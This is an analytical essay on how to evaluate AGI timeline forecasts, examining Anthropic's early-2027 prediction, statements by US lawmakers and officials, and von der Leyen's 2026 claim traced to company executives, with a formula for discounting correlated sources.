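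Anthropic made its prediction in March 2025, when it sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. People usually quote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which Greenblatt traced to Anthropic's blog post about the recommendations. The recommendations themselves have the weaker wording "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the blog post, Anthropic also credits the expectation to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei gives 2026 only as the earliest possibility and adds that powerful AI could take much longer.

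The submission contains one strong claim, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought this implied a probability of maybe 80% by then. That estimate could still be consistent with only a 25% chance by early 2027.

### What would count as powerful AI

Amodei's essay describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer and work for days or weeks without supervision. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed, which Amodei summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

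A country of geniuses is hard to check for, so Greenblatt asked what such a system would be able to automate. He settled on three things:

- all or virtually all research and development of AI itself, at least as fast as people would have managed it
- the remote part of scientific research at almost any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States

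He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous by two months, since he reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. The first item is the most useful to track, because employees of AI companies should be able to tell whether AI is doing their research. Anthropic wouldn't need to release the system for the prediction to come true.

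He noted that some of Anthropic's statements seem to imply a probability above 50% and others one above 25%, and he assumed about 50%. His own estimate was 6%, though he thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years.

Both forecasts give a probability, so a reader who starts out trusting them equally can calculate how much the result should change that trust. Anthropic's forecast gave a 50% chance that powerful AI would not arrive in time, and Greenblatt's gave 94%. If it doesn't arrive in time, that would be mild evidence against Anthropic's forecast, and the reader's trust in it should fall from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.94), or about 35%. If it does, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's forecast, and trust in it should rise to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.06), or about 89%.

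### How 2026 compares

Greenblatt wanted an answer before July 2027. Anthropic had made almost no predictions for the intervening period, apart from Amodei's forecast about how much code AI would write, so Greenblatt wrote some for the company. He started with *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, and shortened its timeline to about 60% of the original so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

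| Month | What Anthropic's date would require |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers about 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast. AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast. AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast. AI completes most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
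| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row. His main reason was METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. The trend pointed to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which he halved to about one working day because work inside a company is messier than a test. He also thought AI might need another one to four years to go from automating engineering to automating everything else on Amodei's list.

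The argument against him that he took most seriously was that AI could hardly do this kind of engineering eighteen months earlier and was now decent at it, so another eighteen months might be enough. He granted that the METR trend was short and that people might be reading too much into it.

Some of what Anthropic predicted for 2026 has happened. In September, Brockman told Stratechery that coding had "changed so significantly over the course of the year" and that engineers were turning into "higher-level managers". This fits the March 2026 row, in which people write very little code by hand and manage AI systems instead. Greenblatt expected this by December, so engineering may have changed somewhat faster than he thought. But Brockman was talking about OpenAI, and his description is too loose to show how much faster. Fried also reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other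 models did a significant part of the supervision during training.

AI has made more progress in mathematics. Astra helped improve a result about gaps between prime numbers. Sanders reports that in December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of the cryptography that protects the internet. Amodei listed proving new theorems among the things powerful AI would do, and that example no longer sounds ambitious.

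The later rows look much harder to meet. On the same December podcast, Altman spoke of "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Meeting the schedule above would require something very similar by February. Altman described full RSI as a button that nobody had yet pushed, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. Such limits would also make the schedule harder to judge, because a prediction about when a technology will emerge can fail if its developers decide to hold back.

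Anthropic's leaders have kept to roughly the same dates. Co-founder Jack Clark said in September 2025 that the company still held something like that prediction. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further off. The early end of that range, January 2027, is in line with the original prediction, but the wording changed from "expect" to "could".

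Greenblatt had said in advance how he would respond to different outcomes in 2026. If June 2026 had matched the table, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to only about 15%, and given it a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2031. If 2026 went as he expected, he thought Anthropic's mistake should be fairly obvious by the end of the year, and that the company should admit it. The evidence so far supports his doubts about early 2027, but gives some reason to think he underestimated the speed of progress in engineering and mathematics.

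### The dissenters

In March 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of short timelines, wrote in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that AGI had "almost zero chance" of arriving in the next two to three years, that is, by March 2028. He accepted the definition of AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, which Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, had given on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast. Marcus did not say when he expected AGI to arrive, so under AI Impacts' rules his statement would get a maximum improbable year but no minimum probable year.

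His argument rests on four abilities that he thought AI still lacked:

- applying an abstract rule to cases unlike anything in its training
- reasoning reliably with abstractions
- keeping track of individual people and things without making up facts about them
- understanding complex sentences

He had published the same list in 2001. He argued that problems unsolved for a quarter of a century probably won't all be solved within three years, and he expected slow, difficult progress on some of them but not others.

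This is a reasonable way to guess when nothing else is known, but part of his evidence soon became outdated. He relied on the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Forlini reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, on which OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%. That result bears directly on the first item on his list but doesn't measure the third, and his forecast still has more than a year to run.

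In August 2026, Huang told investors that AGI had already arrived for many tasks, citing a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 by a system from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. The system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with a long-term memory and a supervising program added, which raised its score from 30% to 100%. Within hours, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, replied that Nvidia had used the public demonstration set, and that a perfect score there is not a perfect score on the benchmark, as 新智元 reports. Huang also limited his claim to "many tasks", which removes most of the meaning of "general".

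### Why the speakers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI. Brockman says that AGI is here and Hassabis says it is two or three years off, yet they may agree completely about what Astra can do. Amodei's forecasts of "two to three years" in 2023 and again in 2025, which sceptics cite as a sign that AGI keeps receding, were about different systems. In 2023 he meant a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and at Davos in 2025 he meant one that beats almost everyone at almost everything.

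Greenblatt used Anthropic's definition, so if he read it correctly, a difference in definitions can't explain why Anthropic's estimate is about 50% and his is about 6%. Even if Anthropic meant only 25%, its estimate would still be about four times his.

Seeing unreleased models may lead people to predict early dates, but it doesn't by itself explain a timeline as short as Anthropic's official one. Amodei sees models months before the public does, but so do Anthropic's staff. Greenblatt knew of nobody there except Amodei and Clark whose timelines were that short, though he thought many of their colleagues' timelines were only somewhat longer.

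The speakers' jobs also matter, since company leaders name earlier dates than outsiders. Marcus thinks AI companies need people to believe in imminent AGI to justify their valuations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered a more innocent explanation in March 2025, quoted by Fortune (2025): people who are "very optimistic about how powerful the present techniques are" are more likely to go and work at the companies. AI Impacts similarly thought optimists were more likely to become AI researchers. Either explanation would account for the earlier dates, so the dates alone aren't evidence for one over the other. It would help to know what the same people said before they were hired, and whether their dates change after they leave.

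The effect of temperament is harder to establish. Altman calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", but in December 2026 he wouldn't commit himself about 2029. None of these explanations fits his retreat in the Forbes profile. He first said that OpenAI had basically built AGI, then said within a few days that he hadn't meant this literally and that AGI still needed a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. His job and personality hadn't changed in that time, and presumably neither had the models available to him.

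## What legislators, ministers and officials have said

Politicians often talk about AI but rarely say when they expect AGI. Most of what they say is about danger, jobs or China, so anyone collecting their claims has to decide whether these statements imply any view about timing.

### Scoring every member of Congress

One independent researcher tried to cover the whole US Congress using two AI models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements about AI and saved quotations and notes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how much competition with China drove their position. The researcher compared these scores with ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. Running the code for more than 500 people costs about $300.

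Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members of Congress, about 28% of the 535 seats. The researcher judged that roughly 20 of the rest, about 5%, took AGI seriously. The published list has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent, which fits the researcher's finding that members' scores for taking AGI seriously showed no obvious partisan split.

The other two scales showed some difference. Most of the members who worried most about a risk to humanity were Democrats, though the rest of that plot showed no clear pattern. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to think about AI only in terms of China.

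The researcher acknowledged that summarising beliefs is subjective, that politicians change their minds, and that much of the project was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote the code and the researcher didn't check it closely. Cross-checking many of the quotations turned up at least one minor mistake but very little fabrication. GPT-4o's scores looked reasonable in spot checks but were noisy.

Random errors in the scores matter for the finding about parties because they make real differences harder to see. Suppose the true correlation between ideology and taking AGI seriously were 0.3, and half the variation in the scores were random error. The correlation in the data would be about 0.3 × √0.5, or 0.21, which is easy to miss in a scatter plot. So the plot is good evidence against a big partisan divide, but not against a modest one.

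### Is the score about AGI?

The researcher printed a quotation for 20 of the 21 people on the list. The other, Dan Crenshaw, is listed because he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Only three of the 20 quotations mention AGI by name, and none gives a year.

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, is among those who come closest to giving a date. He believes we will see new species more intelligent than ourselves "in our lifetime". Sherman was born in 1954, so his lifetime may well end around 2040, but a baby born on the day he spoke could live past 2100. Ted Lieu, also a California Democrat, gives a shorter timeline, saying AI will become "a supersonic jet engine in a few years, with a personality", but nobody could check whether that had happened.

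Other quotations have even less to do with timing, and someone who thought AGI was impossible could sincerely say them. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, says AI will likely be one of the century's most consequential technological transformations. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, compares winning "the war for AI" to having the world's reserve currency.

The score therefore seems to measure mostly how important a member thinks AI is. To learn about timing, a scorer would have to ask something closer to what AI Impacts asked about the statements in its collection: by what year does this statement imply that AGI is more likely than not? Nearly all of these quotations imply no such year.

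The 151 members without quotations are even harder to interpret. Some may have no view about AI, while others may have one but never have had a reason to give it in public. The researcher notes that Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, is on the list on the basis of very few statements. Her printed quotation comes from one House hearing, where she ran out of time and asked the witnesses to reply in writing. She might well have counted as silent if she had sat on a different committee.

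The researcher also noticed that three of the members most concerned about safety have some technical background, and concluded that people who know the technology fear it. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. Three people are too few to support that conclusion, and Beyer may have been worried before he began his studies.

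### A hundred minutes in June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held Tokuda's hearing on 25 June 2025. No member gives a date for AGI in its 78-page transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The dates came from the witnesses, mainly Jack Clark of Anthropic, who spoke about timing at least five times in 100 minutes.

| Speaking to | What Clark said | What it implies |
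|---|---|---|
| The whole committee | Powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Possible by then |
| Darin LaHood | "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" | Expected by then |
| Seth Moulton | Very powerful systems will get built "in single-digit years" | Any time up to mid-2034 |
| Jill Tokuda | Truly powerful systems may exist "in several years", and society should be ready to discuss the effects in three or four | Perhaps 2028 or 2029 |
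| Ro Khanna | "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" | Certain by then |

Clark moved from "could" to "expect" to "arrives" without any new evidence. Anthropic's written submission and blog post from that March differ in the same way, so the shift was probably not just a slip under questioning. The longer periods don't strictly contradict the short ones, since something that happens in 2026 also happens within single-digit years. But a reporter who left after Moulton's turn could have written a quite different story from one who arrived for Khanna's.

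Nobody on the committee asked Clark how confident he was in his date or what it was based on. Khanna came closest to using the date. He asked when the government would need standard tests for dangerous AI, and Clark said it should ideally have them within a year, before powerful AI arrived.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, first said that nobody knows when AGI might arrive, but that people in San Francisco increasingly think it will be sooner than anyone is ready for. He later described superintelligence as a theoretical technology that could come about "in the next several years".

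The committee members mostly expressed alarm. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced an AGI Safety Act. He defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. With that definition, he could reasonably legislate for AGI without knowing when it will arrive.

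Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to making his own timeline claim. He said he understood that AI systems "will soon have the capability" to do their own research and development. Some people define AGI by that milestone, but "soon" doesn't specify a date.

Moran said this while leading up to a question, and he apparently believed it. Such premises can be more informative than the questions themselves. Tokuda asked whether it was "possible" that a country could lose control of its AI and produce an independent superintelligent actor, which shows only that she thought the subject worth some of her five minutes. Staff also often write these questions. The chairman had called the hearing to discuss why American AI must lead, so a member who wanted to talk about something other than China had to depart from its stated topic.

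Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, treated the hearing as a sign of a real change in Congress. The vocabulary had certainly changed. But the writer acknowledged that this interpretation of the hearing might be wishful thinking, and noted that Congress also seemed ready to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years.

Less formal meetings since then have produced a similar mixture. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), in the copy from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable held by a House Oversight subcommittee in April 2026. Min, a California Democrat, said people would start feeling the effects "very soon" and feared a revolution. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire" because Congress had failed to act. These are timelines for unrest and bad policy, which a careless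 collector could mistake for AGI timelines.

Congress continues to hear from people who forecast when AGI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI timelines, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

### An adviser after leaving office

In March 2025, after leaving government, Joe Biden's top AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, told Ezra Klein in an interview that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. His claim was unusually complete for someone who had recently held office, because it included a deadline, a rough probability and a definition of AGI.

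The claim became less precise as people passed it on. In his show notes for the episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Klein writes that people tell him AGI is arriving in "just a couple of years", or about 2027. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, a former colleague of Klein's writes that Buchanan expects "transformative AI" before the end of the decade. Transformative AI is a different milestone from AGI, and that deadline could be nearly two years after the end of Trump's term.

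Buchanan's interview has an advantage as evidence because he gave it after leaving office. He no longer had to clear his words with the White House, and he had seen what the government knew until two months earlier. But he wasn't a randomly chosen former official. According to Klein's show notes, Buchanan was one of many people who had contacted him to convey how urgent the issue was, and former officials who think AGI is 30 years away have little reason to do so.

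Buchanan also had a record to defend. He said that Biden's team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office and that its successors would have to deal with. Predicting that AGI will arrive shortly after he left makes that work look farsighted and leaves the hardest decisions to those successors. The forecast may still be sincere, but this is a reason not to treat him as a neutral observer.

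Klein pressed Buchanan on why nobody could say what to do about something this big if it was two or three years away. Buchanan answered that a person can see a technology coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He defended the limits on selling advanced chips to China as a way to buy time, and the government's AI Safety Institute as a way to prepare.

The answer is reasonable, but it makes his belief harder to infer from the administration's actions, since people with much longer timelines could support both policies. The episode's title is much stronger than the interview supports. Marcus complained that Klein was too certain AGI was imminent, and Klein's evidence from "the government" was a forecast by one man who no longer worked there.

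### A minister's written answer

The British government has been much more guarded. In January 2026 the technology secretary received a parliamentary question about what steps the secretary was taking to develop safety mechanisms for AGI. Nine days later, Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied for the department in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". He added that the government's plans included preparing for "the possibility of very rapid AI progress".

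He gave no date and no probability. The word "possibility", which appears twice, is as uninformative as "could". He said the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies severe risks from AI, was building up evidence so that ministers could prepare.

Officials usually draft such answers and a minister approves them, so the text is good evidence of the position the department was willing to defend that month but poor evidence of what Narayan privately expects. The missing date is less significant than it may seem, because nobody had asked for one. If an MP had asked when the government expected AGI, the same answer would have been a deliberate refusal to name a year.

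### The White House renames AI

In the United States, President Trump has made official documents harder to search for timeline claims by having them call AI "super intelligence". He announced the change in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*) and signed an executive order to that effect a week later. The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The only consultation the order cited was a social media poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

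Most people who make forecasts use "superintelligence" to mean a milestone well beyond AGI, but a federal document that uses the new term may be about a chatbot that helps people fill in forms. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that Trump "Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence", though he was giving a new name to technology that already existed. A program that searched for arrival claims could easily record this as the US government declaring on 29 September 2026 that superintelligence had arrived.

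Executives from six companies, including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, signed an accord on the same day. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the accord as separate from the order. Zuckerberg had written in 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight", and a collector also shouldn't read his signature as a new claim that it is.

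Trump has kept to the new term in conversation. When a reporter asked who should be held accountable if an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, he began his answer with "It's not AI, it's SI" (Roll Call, *Press Gaggle*, 2026). By 9 October he was calling anyone who says "artificial intelligence" the enemy. The order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*), so companies can still use any term they like. But federal officials now have a reason to avoid the usual words, and a collector who searches only for "AGI" may miss their claims.

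When discussing AI's future, Trump has talked about competition and played down danger. His November 2025 order on AI for science, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), says America is in "a race for global technology dominance". The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports that he favoured self-regulation over government rules at the September 2026 gathering of executives. A week earlier, as paraphrased in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he dismissed warnings of catastrophe and insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon. That remark is about when robots might attack, not when AGI will arrive, since someone could expect AGI next year and think it will be harmless.

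A president's speech is better evidence of what his government is about to do than of what he believes about technology. Trump's remark at the United Nations became an order within seven days, but it did not indicate when he expects AI to surpass people.

### What Americans say about China

Krishnamoorthi told the June 2025 hearing that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". But participants at a meeting in the Capitol that September warned against assuming that the United States and China were in the same race towards AGI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). They said that American companies tend to stress breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries.

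Tokuda said that China aims to be the world leader in AI by 2030, the only date for China mentioned at the hearing. China could achieve that without anyone having built AGI.

Another witness in June, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI, but gave no source. All of these descriptions come from people in Washington, so they can't show when Chinese officials expect AGI.

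### Urgency without a year

Two-thirds of the company statements tabulated earlier contain a year or a number of years. None of the 20 quotations from Congress contains a year, and only Lieu's gives a rough period, "a few years". This comparison makes the companies look somewhat more specific than they are, because their statements were chosen for being about timing. Even so, when Clark repeatedly named 2026 in front of members of Congress, none of them offered a date of their own.

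Officials often talk about a race instead. This isn't necessarily a sign of short timelines, because they may not mean a race to build superintelligence. Beall told the committee that there are two races, the familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage using AI, and "humanity against time" on the way to superintelligence.

John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, spoke of a new space race run on algorithms, chips and data, which fits the first sense of "race". Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, explicitly meant the second, saying that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the 21st century. That implies superintelligence will arrive before 2100, which is a very loose forecast, if he meant it as a forecast at all. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said that the finish line is far less clear than it was for the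 Moon landing and "may be" AGI. A collector therefore has to find out which sense a speaker means before inferring a timeline from the word.

Officials also have a good reason not to name a year. The meeting in the Capitol brought together about 80 people, including Foster and Lieu, under a rule that forbids attributing remarks to individuals. Some participants expected AGI this decade, others expected it in ten or twenty years, and some thought the idea too incoherent or too distant to deserve attention now. They largely agreed that the government should take "no-regrets" steps, such as improving its ability to test AI systems, which would be worthwhile whoever was right. Officials who follow that advice don't need to name a year, and may end up defending the date instead of the policy if they do.

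An official's silence about dates is therefore weak evidence that they expect AGI to be far off. Surveys of policymakers can avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question. The few dates volunteered in political settings tend to trace back to a company. Clark brought Anthropic's forecast to the committee, and Klein had been hearing from people in AI laboratories as well as from Buchanan. When a serving leader names a year, as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did in a 2025 speech, it is worth finding out who supplied it.

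## How one official's date was traced to company executives

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, made her claim while arguing for a more flexible EU budget. The EU had designed its current budget in 2019 and 2020 and had committed 90% of it in advance. She used AI as an example of how much can change in the meantime. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she says that when the EU negotiated that budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She adds, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

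Von der Leyen gave the speech on 20 May 2025, so "next year" meant 2026. She gave no probability, and she didn't say who "we" were or why their date was now 24 years earlier.

She had been much less sure eighteen months earlier. "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason," she told an international summit in November 2023, according to *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023). She added that some people said five years and others disagreed. She also called the independence of scientists essential and asked for "objective scientific checks and balances".

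### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to ask what the claim was based on. The Commission eventually handed over its sources and quotations, as Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. They came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

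Anthropic's March 2025 blog post is the closest match among the company statements tabulated earlier. It uses the word "expect" and gives the date as late 2026. But Anthropic was predicting "powerful AI", which is far more demanding than AI that approaches human reasoning.

The 2050 date looks more like a survey result, since it falls between the medians of the 2018 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier. If the Commission took its old date from researchers and its new one from executives, much of the 24-year shift came from switching sources. Researchers' estimates had also moved earlier, but were still far from 2026.

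A disclosure like this also may not show what the speechwriter relied on, because staff who have to justify a sentence months later may look for support that the speechwriter never saw. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a Commission reply to a request for documents included at least one link generated by ChatGPT. The Commission answered that its staff use AI daily but "there is always human oversight". RTÉ doesn't identify the request. If it was the one about the speech, somebody may have searched for the sources only after ICCL asked. Even then, the disclosure would show which evidence the Commission was prepared to endorse.

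### The letter and the reply

On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Kris Shrishak works for ICCL and signed the letter.

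The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* reprints a long extract from the letter, which calls von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate". The signatories argue that the three executives were marketing their products, and that profit and ideology drove their claims. They say Europe loses credibility as a source of scientific knowledge when the head of the Commission repeats such claims without an independent check. They also fear that she is helping to inflate a financial bubble. They ask her to retract the statement, examine companies' claims about AI more carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories include computer scientists as well as cognitive scientists and psychologists, whose expertise is relevant to the disputed phrase, "human reasoning".

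The disclosure largely supports the charge that the Commission arrived at its date unscientifically. Whether the date is inaccurate is a separate question. Von der Leyen had called for independent scientists to evaluate AI's risks, but the Commission then based its forecast on statements by three executives whose companies sell AI or the chips it runs on.

The second charge is about AI itself, and the executives' motives can't settle it, because people can be right about a product they are selling. According to CADE's summary, the letter stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That claim goes too far, because METR had already published measurements showing that AI could complete longer and longer software tasks. These data didn't establish that AI would reason like a person by 2026, but the Commission would have been much easier to defend if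 it had cited them.

The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. It said it meant that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that old forecasts should not dictate its plans. Its spokesperson described responsible planning as preparing for several possible futures rather than guessing which one will come.

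The speech partly supports this reply. Right after the sentences about AI, von der Leyen said it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. Her case for flexibility would be just as strong if AI reached human reasoning in 2032. But in ordinary English, "now we expect this to happen already next year" is a forecast of one scenario. The Commission replaced it with a safer claim but did not withdraw it.

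The spokesperson was also denying a stronger claim than von der Leyen had made, since she said "approach" rather than "reach". MLex also reported that she claimed AI would "reach human-level reasoning", and a news aggregator summary credited to saubeidl, *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, has AI "reaching parity with human intelligence by 2026". The headline on Combs's article is about superintelligence. Someone who collected only these reports would record three different milestones that von der Leyen didn't state.

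Shrishak and Birhane argue that such speculation affects what the EU does. Their best evidence is the Commission's AI Continent plan, which says the next generation of models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Their spending figures are less convincing. The Commission expects its in-house AI tool to cost about €7 million over three years, but an organisation might well spend that much on software without having any view about AGI. The tool relies on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. All of that spending came before the speech, and much of it came before ChatGPT was released.

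### Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026?

By December 2026, the year von der Leyen named was almost over, and AI was already helping to produce new mathematics and find weaknesses in cryptography. This makes the 2050 date the easier half of her claim to judge. It would be very odd to say that such systems will only begin to approach human reasoning in another 24 years. The Commission was right to drop the 2050 date, and the letter's word "inaccurate" is harder to defend now.

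The 2026 date is harder to judge because "approach" has no clear threshold. An enthusiast could have said in 2020 that AI was approaching human reasoning, and a sceptic could still deny it in 2026 by pointing to the remaining gap. "Human reasoning" is also vague about which people are meant and what they are reasoning about.

If the claim means that the best AI systems can match capable people on many hard, well-defined problems, it came true. OpenAI's Astra, for example, got a nearly perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test.

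If AGI means AI that reasons about as well as an ordinary person on nearly everything, whether it has arrived is disputed. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is close to that standard, and in September 2026 he thought it premature to say AGI had arrived. If AGI means matching the best human thinkers in all areas, 2026 was too early by Demis Hassabis's estimate, which puts it two to three years away.

A collector should therefore record the 2026 claim as unresolvable, even though it is tempting to score it as a success on a loose reading. A checkable version would have named a test and a comparison group. For example, she could have said that by the end of 2026 an AI system would outscore the median adult on a broad set of reasoning problems its developers had never seen. That kind of detail would be out of place in a budget speech, which is probably one reason politicians' claims are so rarely checkable.

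### Twelve claims that amount to fewer than two

Von der Leyen's date came from three executives, Amodei, Altman and Huang, so it added almost no new evidence about when the milestone would arrive. If a collector in mid-2025 had listed all four as people who expected dramatic progress soon, the list would still have looked stronger than one with only the executives, because it would have included a senior official who doesn't sell AI.

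Statistics has a formula for how much such overlap matters. Suppose that n speakers each name a date, and that their errors are about equally large. Let r be the average correlation between two speakers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if the speakers always miss by the same amount in the same direction. The effective number of independent statements is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

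The formula comes from comparing how far off the averages of independent and correlated dates are likely to be. If each speaker's error has variance v (a measure of spread, in squared units), the average of m independent dates has an error with variance v/m. For n correlated dates, the variance is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), because averaging doesn't cancel the part of the error that speakers share. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

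For 12 statements with r = 0.6, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 11 × 0.6, or 7.6, and 12 ÷ 7.6 is about 1.6, so they carry about as much information as 1.6 independent statements. If a single speaker is typically off by five years, the average of these 12 would be off by about four years, compared with about 1.4 years for 12 independent speakers.

Adding more statements that rely on the same evidence hardly helps. With 24 statements the effective number is still about 1.6, and it can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.7, however many the collector adds. Twelve speakers with a correlation of 0.3 would have an effective number of 2.8, so it is better to look for people who rely on different evidence.

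The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation between errors in AGI dates until AGI arrives. Correlation between errors is also different from agreement, since speakers who separately examined good evidence might all name the same year and be right.

The same reasoning applies to the critics. More than 200 people signed one text, which later signatories could read before adding their names. The increase from 73 signatories shows wide support for the objection, but it is much weaker evidence against the forecast than another 130 separate assessments would have been.

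### Recording where a date came from

Collectors can't measure r, but they can often find out who borrowed a claim from whom. The original-source field for von der Leyen's claim would hold the text of her speech, which doesn't refer to Amodei, Huang or Altman. Collectors therefore need a separate field for the cited basis, meaning the evidence or person the speaker relied on.

| Statement | Cited basis | How it is known |
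|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, May 2025: AI will approach human reasoning "next year" | Amodei, Huang and Altman | ICCL's request for information |
| Jack Clark, June 2025: powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic's own forecast | He spoke for Anthropic, which had published the same dates |
| Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, 2025: machines surpass human intelligence "for the first time" | None given, though he endorsed Huang in the same speech | Shrishak and Birhane |
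| Von der Leyen, September 2026: it is time to slow down | "The CEOs of the most advanced companies" | She said so in the speech |

The collector can then group claims by where they came from. If eight of twelve statements trace back to three executives and the other four have separate origins, the collection has at most seven sources. The number may be lower, because the executives follow the same research and talk to many of the same people. When a speaker gives no basis, the collector should enter "none given" rather than "own judgement", which would count any borrowed claims as independent.

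Checking a claim also requires reading the source cited for it. The Commission cited a feature in Nature to support a claim by its research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, that AI boosts patents. Science|Business found that the feature doesn't mention AI's effect on patents and quotes several materials scientists who were somewhat sceptical of big technology companies' claims.

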